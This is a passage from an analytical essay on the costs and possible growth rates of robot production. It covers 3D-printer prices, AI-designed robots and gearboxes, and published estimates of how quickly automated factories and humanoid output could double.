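| MakerBot Cupcake kit, 2009 | $750 | 1.3 litres | $580 |
| Creality Ender 3, 2018 | $200 | 12.1 litres | $17 |

The first fall in price came partly from selling a smaller machine that buyers had to assemble themselves. The Cupcake cost a fortieth as much as the Dimension but could print only a tenth of the volume, so the price per litre fell about fourfold. The second fall was much larger per litre than the prices alone suggest, because the Ender 3 was cheaper than the Cupcake and had nine times its print volume. The Dimension still had an advantage over both, because its heated chamber kept parts from warping as they cooled.

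A key Stratasys patent on the process expired in 2009, which allowed other companies to sell such printers. Adrian Bowyer at the University of Bath had started the RepRap project in 2005 to develop a printer that could make many of its own plastic parts, and its members published their designs for anyone to use. New makers could copy these designs and skip much of the research, and they bought motors and electronics that other industries already used in large numbers.

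The expiry of a patent doesn't always have this effect. An important patent on laser sintering, which fuses powder with a laser, expired in 2014. In 2021, Formlabs began shipping a relatively cheap sintering printer for about $18,500. The machine needs a laser and careful temperature control, which are harder to simplify than a nozzle that melts plastic.

Makers surely also learned from producing millions of printers, but a learning rate calculated from these prices would overstate the effect of experience, because some of the savings came from competition, free designs and cheap parts. Much of the fall in price could happen only once. A robot maker could get similar savings if the patents on an expensive gearbox expired or somebody published a good design for one. Cheap plastic printers won't replace the machine tools, though, because robots need strong, precise metal parts, and industrial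 metal printers still cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### Cheap robots in expensive factories

Suppose a robot costs $10,000 to build, including $2,000 for machines and buildings at the robot maker and its suppliers. If that $2,000 stays the same while everything else becomes 90% cheaper, the robot will cost $2,800, and machines and buildings will account for 71% of that. Making everything else free would save only another $800.

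Equipment matters even more for robots that build robots, because they have to reproduce the factories too. If every $10,000 robot requires $30,000 of factory equipment, doubling the stock of both costs $40,000 per robot. Cutting the robot's price to $1,000 lowers that to $31,000, a saving of only 22.5%. So Davidson and Hadshar's argument that each fall in cost shortens the next doubling has to hold for equipment as well.

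Cheap robots could still make factories more productive without making the machines cheaper. A workshop that runs its lathes for eight hours a day could use robots to run them for 20. If the lathes lasted as many years as before, the equipment cost of each gear would fall by 60%. Leading chip fabs already run day and night, so they have little to gain from this. Cheap robot labour should therefore lower the cost of a robot's gears sooner than the cost of its chips.

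## Whether robots and design software can speed up physical production

AI could speed up physical production by designing better robots and machine parts, or by controlling the robots that make them. Researchers have built and tested several machines designed by software, but they have mostly measured how well the machines work rather than how much they cost. There is very little experience with robots that build robots. Most estimates are based on what today's factories produce and what would happen if those factories no longer needed people.

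### From evolved crawlers to outdoor robots

In *Automatic Design and Manufacture of Robotic Lifeforms* (2000), Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack used a program to evolve simple crawling machines out of bars, motors and artificial neurons. The program made random changes to simulated robots and kept the ones that moved best. They then made some of these robots with a 3D printer. Lipson and Pollack judged the machines by how they moved rather than by cost.

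Evolution of this kind can take thousands or even millions of simulated robots to find one worth building. *Efficient automatic design of robots* (Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that needed only ten. It started with a soft block containing 64 randomly placed holes and 64 patches of muscle. The simulator calculated how a small change to any hole or muscle would affect the robot's speed, so the program could improve all of them at once. In under 30 seconds on a laptop, it turned a block that barely moved into a legged robot that covered half its length every second.

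This is relevant to the model by McNerney and colleagues, in which tightly connected parts slow progress because designers choose new versions at random. The soft robot's shape and muscles were tightly connected. Over 100 trials, the designs averaged 0.45 body lengths per second, but only 0.31 when the program couldn't change the muscles and 0.08 when it couldn't change the shape. Because the program calculated which way to change each part, it could handle these connections in a few steps. However, this method needs a simulator that can calculate the effect of every change, and Matthews and colleagues warn that the method may not easily extend to metal and rotary motors, which most robots use.

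The researchers built the robot by casting silicone in 3D-printed moulds, sealing two halves together and pumping air into the muscles. They also dusted the robot and the floor with cornstarch to match the friction in the simulation. The robot moved significantly further than one with a random design. According to Scientific American's *AI Designs Little Robots in 30 Seconds, and They Keep Sprouting Legs*, Sam Kriegman, one of the researchers, was excited that it moved in the right direction at all, because simulated robots often fail when built. The researchers measured the robot's movement but not its production cost, and they did much of the work by hand.

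A later paper from Kriegman's group at Northwestern University, *Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026), describes legged robots made of modules, each of which is a working robot by itself. AI tested combinations of modules in simulation, and the researchers assembled the best designs with three, four and five legs. Outdoors, these robots crossed gravel, mud, tree roots and uneven bricks without human help, according to Live Science's *AI compressed billions of years of evolution into seconds*. This is a big advance on a soft robot that crept between rails, but the researchers tested movement and resistance to damage, not cost or useful work.

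### Gearboxes and machine parts

Better actuators would matter more to the cost of a humanoid, since actuators make up so much of it. *COMPAct* (Singh, Kapa and colleagues, 2025) presents software that designs planetary gearboxes for a given motor. The software tries every allowed combination of gear teeth and sizes, which takes from a fraction of a second to a few minutes, and then produces a model ready for 3D printing. The "cost" it minimises is a score that combines weight, width and efficiency, not an amount of money.

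The researchers printed two of the gearboxes in plastic and measured their power losses. The software had predicted that the simpler one would lose 4%, but it lost 20 to 40%. With a 30% loss instead of 4%, a robot's joint would draw 37% more power for the same movement. The researchers attribute the extra loss to the printer, which couldn't make gear teeth in exactly the right shape. Precisely machined metal gears should come closer to the prediction, but they are slower and more expensive to make.

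In *Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications*, Huang, Dong and Zhao (2026) designed a motor and gearbox together for a jumping robot leg. Simulating every motor in detail would have taken too long, so they simulated 1,000 designs for each of seven motor layouts and fitted simple formulas to the results. Their program used the formulas to search for actuators that were light, strong and good at jumping. They built one and compared it with a widely used commercial actuator. Theirs was 18.6% lighter, and it made the leg jump 12% higher when both actuators ran at twice their rated torque.

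| Device | Measure | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple printed gearbox | Efficiency | 96% | 60–80% |
| Compound printed gearbox | Efficiency | 93.8% | About 60% |
| Software-designed actuator | Height of jump | 1.01 m | 0.84 m |
| Commercial actuator | Height of jump | 0.93 m | 0.75 m |

The model overestimated both jumps, but it correctly predicted that the new actuator would be better. The actual advantage was larger than the 8% it predicted. A simulation can therefore help designers choose between two actuators even if it can't predict exactly how either will perform.

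If all 24 joints of a humanoid used the new actuator instead of the commercial one, the robot would weigh about four kilograms less, which would reduce the load on its knees. But Huang and colleagues didn't measure what the actuator cost to make. The new actuator has a gear ratio of about 33 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for the commercial one, so its gearbox could well be more expensive.

General-purpose AI can also redesign parts. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), a language model changed about 1,650 values in the computer model of a magnesium stent, a small tube that holds a blood vessel open. Using only 15 simulations, it reduced its target measure of strain by a third. An established industrial program reduced it by a tenth from the same starting point. The language model's work cost $19, which would be about a fifth of a cent per part if spread over 10,000 robot parts.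 The price of such a redesign therefore hardly matters compared with whether the new part is cheaper to make, which a strain simulation doesn't measure.

Whole mechanisms are harder because their parts have to work together as they move. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) found that AI agents succeeded much more often when they organised their physical tests around what the mechanism was supposed to do than when they only had simulation tools available. *Bridging Language and Physics* (2026) points out that language models have trouble interpreting what happens to their designs in simulation. Most of the robots that language models have designed are simple crawlers or flat robots made of blocks.

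### Why physical designs take longer to check

Software can check most of a digital circuit before anyone manufactures it, because each signal only has to count as a zero or a one. Designers can therefore reject thousands of bad versions cheaply.

A tiny error in the shape of a gear's teeth changes the friction, which changes how hot the gearbox gets and how quickly it wears. Simulations only approximate these effects, so engineers usually build a prototype, find out what the simulation missed and try again.

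Suppose a new gearbox needs four rounds, each with 60 days of design and 30 days of building and testing. That takes 360 days. If AI cuts the design work to one day per round, the four rounds take 124 days, which is 2.9 times as fast. Making design instant would save only four more days. But if better simulations also cut the rounds from four to two, the project would take 62 days. Once design is fast, AI can help most by reducing the number of prototypes or the time needed to build and test them.

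Some tests are slow however good the designer is. RethinkX's example of cheap robot labour depends on a robot working for 40,000 hours. To test a gearbox for that long, engineers would need to run it day and night for more than four and a half years. They can use heavier loads to wear it out sooner, but then they have to assume that it would fail in the same way under normal loads. Testing a hundred gearboxes at once gives a better estimate of how many fail early, but none of them reaches 40,000 hours any sooner.

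A humanoid's body is especially hard to change. Even lengthening the thigh shifts the robot's balance and changes the forces on its other joints, so software trained on the old body may no longer work well. *Toward Physical Recursive Self-Improvement* (Liu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design loop in which a robot's experience guides improvements to both its body and its control software. For each new body, a program would train control software, then use the results to choose the next body.

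Liu and colleagues favour changing the body, but they acknowledge good reasons to keep it fixed. If the body stays the same, companies can share training data, reuse control software and build up evidence that the robot is safe. They can also make more robots of the same design. A company that changed the body every few months could lose some of the experience that Wright's law depends on.

### Robots on their own production line

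The humanoid maker Figure raised production from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days, doubling its rate about every 26 days. It has delivered more than 350 of its latest model. This doesn't show that robots and the equipment used to make them could double that quickly, because Figure was expanding one factory from almost nothing and could buy parts from existing suppliers.

Industrial arms have helped to build robots for years, and humanoids have now begun to help too. In a 1X video described in TechRadar's *They're building each other*, Neo humanoids assist on the line that produces them, while a large human workforce does the assembly. Estimates of robot doubling times concern a much more demanding case, in which machines also do all the work of making parts, machine tools and factories.

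### Two quick estimates of the doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the robot doubling time in two ways. The first compares the value of factories with the value of what they produce. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (They print both figures as billions but must mean trillions, and the ratio is the same.) If all of this output could be new buildings and equipment, manufacturing would double its stock of them in about two years.

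New factories could start producing before the two years were up, which would shorten the doubling time. But some equipment would wear out and human workers would need to be paid, which would lengthen it. The table shows the size of these effects, assuming that a tenth of the equipment wears out each year and that labour makes up half of costs, which is Davidson and Hadshar's very rough figure.

| Assumption | Growth per year (natural logarithms) | Doubling time |
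|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers reinvest all output, and nothing wears out | 0.48 | 1.4 years |
| A tenth of the equipment wears out each year | 0.38 | 1.8 years |
| Half of output also goes to pay workers | 0.14 | 4.9 years |

Free labour makes the biggest difference. Davidson and Hadshar expect automated factories to gain further by running day and night, and think that AI management could make production two to four times as fast. These gains shorten their estimate from two years to one year or less. Their calculation leaves out the mines and power stations that manufacturing depends on, which would have to grow too.

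Their second estimate is of how soon a humanoid could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. They imagine a robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Doubling the number of robots takes longer than earning back their price, because the maker has to pay for new factories up front. Suppose machines and buildings account for $20,000 of the robot's price, with their cost spread over ten years. To double the number of robots in a year, the maker would have to buy ten years' worth of equipment at the start, for $200,000. Adding the other $80,000 of the price brings the total to $280,000, which the robot takes 14 months to earn. Building factories in a hurry would add more. These corrections raise Davidson and Hadshar's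 estimate of the doubling time to one or two years, and cheap AI engineers and managers bring it back to about one. Davidson and Hadshar are not very confident in the result. The main part of their essay suggests about a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years".

The estimate also depends on robots being much better than they are now. The household robot in the earlier example was slow and made mistakes, so an hour of its work was worth 22.5% of an hour of human work. At that rate, a robot working three times as many hours as a person would earn only $27,000 a year and take 3.7 years to pay back $100,000. The household robot lasted three years, so it would wear out before paying back that amount.

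### Binder's calculation

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, tried to include the whole supply chain. Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The latest detailed tables cover about 400 industries in 2017. Other tables show each industry's buildings and equipment.

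Each industry's output can replace materials that other industries use up, replace worn-out equipment, add new equipment or go to consumers. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's longer series on the subject, sets consumption to zero and finds the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together. With a single industry, the calculation would be

growth rate = (1 − materials − wear) / equipment

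where all three quantities are per dollar of yearly output. If a dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials, wears out 5 cents of equipment and needs 80 cents of equipment in place, the growth rate is 0.45 / 0.8, or 0.56 a year. Output then doubles in 1.2 years. Binder's central estimate is the same at the rate at which factories use their equipment now, though it comes from all the industries at once.

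The table converts his growth rates into doubling times. Each row adds a cost to those above it.

| Costs included | Equipment used as now | Equipment used day and night, with breaks for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and AI computing cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Buildings and equipment take time to become useful | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
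| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The most important assumption is that robots and AI can do all the work of physical production. Binder prices a humanoid at $30,000 and assumes that it replaces human work worth $30 an hour, 24 hours a day, so it pays for itself in six weeks. He thinks that AI capable of all human cognitive work could also operate robots this well, since people already do skilled work by remote control. Brooks would object that robots can't learn dexterity without a much better sense of touch. Binder replies that simple grippers can do a great deal under intelligent control, and that factories can redesign their tools so that robot arms can use them without fingers.

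Binder also writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing wouldn't affect growth significantly, but his own figures show the doubling time rising from 1.2 years to 2.1. Those figures assume equipment is used as it is now and leave out the costs of mining and delays. Even so, robots could be several times slower than people and the economy could still double about every two years, provided that robots could do every job. In this calculation, their speed matters less than whether there are jobs they can't do at all.

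If there are only a few such jobs, people freed from other work could do them. Binder calculates that if humans had to keep doing one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of workers. This assumes that people can easily move to the remaining jobs, which would be harder if those jobs needed years of training.

In Binder's fast-growing economy, robot manufacturing would make up only 1.4% of output, while machinery would rise from 1.1% to 17.1% and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Making robots cheaper would therefore add little to growth once they are capable enough. Cheaper machine tools and buildings would help much more, but most factory equipment has become cheaper only slowly.

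### Delays, chips and the first few years

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder drops the assumption that robots would use today's production methods. Automated companies wouldn't need offices, and they could buy cheaper machines that wear out sooner. They could also return to older methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which used more workers but less machinery for each ton of steel. That would be worthwhile if robot workers were cheap. Binder estimates that with changes like these, an automated economy could double in four to eight months.

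Construction delays matter more at such speeds. If equipment produces new equipment at a yearly rate a, and there is a delay of T years before the new equipment starts work, the growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e⁻ᵍᵀ

The table shows the effect of a six-month delay.

| Yearly rate a | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 14 months | 18 months |
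| 2 | 4.2 months | 7.3 months |
| 4 | 2.1 months | 4.9 months |

In the third row, better designs make equipment twice as productive as in the second. This halves the doubling time if there is no delay, but shortens it by only a third if there is a six-month delay. AI that designed better machines would also have to speed up construction to get the full benefit.

One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought production of advanced chips might be the main obstacle to doubling every year. Binder replied that chip factories are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so such an economy could afford to build many more. The commenter answered that money might not be enough to expand such a complicated industry quickly. Another commenter suggested that only the most advanced chips would be a problem. Input-output tables can't settle this, because they describe industries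 rather than individual suppliers. For example, no amount of spending on other machinery would replace ASML's EUV machines. The question is whether AI and robots could work well enough with older types of chip, or could expand ASML's production as fast as everything else.

The yearly doubling also applies only once the economy makes fewer consumer goods and services and more machine tools than it does today. Binder estimates that once AI could do all human work, electricity production would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would reach tens of millions within a few years.

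A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thought Binder's work showed that such growth was possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it was. That criticism is fair, because the calculation assumes capable AI, and people may decide to regulate robots or consume much more of the output. Binder thinks competition between countries would make it hard to hold back for long.

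### How many humanoids factories could make by 2030

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI (Denain and Rivière, 2026), starts from existing factories and suppliers. It assumes that demand for robots surges but ordinary human engineers, managers and workers still run production. It mostly sets aside the possibility of robots building robots.

They estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. They don't expect this pace to last, partly because most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Production of industrial arms, an older and much larger business, was doubling only about every eight years.

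Building a factory takes six to nine months in China if there is no limit on spending, and two years or more in most Western countries. American companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months. Denain and Rivière calculate that making ten million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000.

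Reducers limit production more than any other part. A typical humanoid in their calculation has six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry uses any. Halving the number of planetary reducers in each robot wouldn't raise that limit, because the cycloidal ones would still run out. An engineer would have to reduce both, and then the supply of strain wave reducers, a third type, would limit production to about a million humanoids a year.

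A limit of 500,000 is about 30 times 2025 production, or five doublings. Suppliers can also expand. Reducers need much less precision than chips. Denain and Rivière think output could grow at least fourfold by 2030, or 10 to 30 times if demand surged.

They then suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027, when production has reached roughly 200,000 humanoids a year. By the end of 2030, they consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. Production above 15 million a year would require things to go unusually well. Reaching 1.5 to 3 million means doubling annual production every 9 to 12 months. Binder's result looks similar but describes the doubling of something other than annual humanoid production.

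| | Denain and Rivière | Binder |
|---|---|---|
| What doubles | Yearly production of humanoids | Output of a whole automated economy, including machines, metals and energy |
| Who does the work | People | Robots and AI that can do everything people do |
| Where extra parts come from | Human-run suppliers that expand | Automated factories that also reproduce themselves |
| When growth starts | A surge in demand at the end of 2027 | Whenever AI becomes capable enough |

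A single product can grow much faster than the economy around it, because its makers can take workers, steel and machines from other industries. Three million humanoids at $30,000 each would cost $90 billion, less than a tenth of a percent of world output. Humanoid makers could double production several times before putting much pressure on steel or electricity supplies. Binder's economy can't draw on outside industries, so its growth depends on how fast everything in it can be reproduced. Both estimates could therefore be right. Production of 3 million humanoids in 2030 would be consistent with yearly doubling in a fully automated economy, but it wouldn't be evidence for such doubling if people were still doing most of the work.

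If humanoid robots could do assembly work, there would soon be enough of them to staff their own assembly plants. Assembling ten million humanoids a year would take 120,000 human workers. About 190,000 robots could replace them, each working 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed, and the plants would produce that many robots in a week. The obstacle to automating assembly is therefore the robots' ability rather than their number. Making the parts, and the machines that make the parts, would take many more workers and a wider range of skills.

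### What free assembly labour would save

Denain and Rivière's figures also suggest how much assembly work goes into a humanoid. If 40,000 to 120,000 people make ten million a year, each robot takes 8 to 24 hours of work, which costs $240 to $720 at $30 an hour. A smaller factory needs more hours per robot. Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people at a plant that, by Denain and Rivière's estimate, could make about 6,000 humanoids a year. That is 167 hours, or $5,000, per robot.

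Suppose assembly labour is a fifth of the cost of a $30,000 robot, a larger share than any of these figures and well above Unitree's 8%. If robots did the assembly for free, each robot would cost $6,000 less to make. Adding more assembly robots after that might raise production, but there would be no assembly wages left to save.

Larger savings would require robots to replace labour at the suppliers too. Suppose that at every stage, from assembling the robot to making its smallest parts, 20% of the cost is labour, 60% is parts and materials, 15% is machines and buildings, and 5% is everything else, such as profit and payments for mineral rights. The table shows the robot's cost if robot labour is free and every company passes on its savings.

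| Where robots replace human labour | Cost of the robot |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | $30,000 |
| Final assembly | $24,000 |
| Final assembly and the companies that supply it | $20,400 |
| Every stage of making parts and materials | $15,000 |
| Every stage, and the making of machines and buildings | $6,000 |

The shares are illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Wages that make up a fifth of the cost at each stage add up to half of the robot's cost, because the price of every part includes the wages of the people who made the part and its materials. The last step saves the most in this example, but it requires robots that can build machine tools and factories, which is much harder than helping on an assembly line.

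Robot labour wouldn't be free either. If it cost a tenth as much as human labour at every stage, the robot in the last row would cost $8,400 instead of $6,000. Any further fall would have to come from cheaper robot labour, lower profits, or designs that need less material and less machine time.
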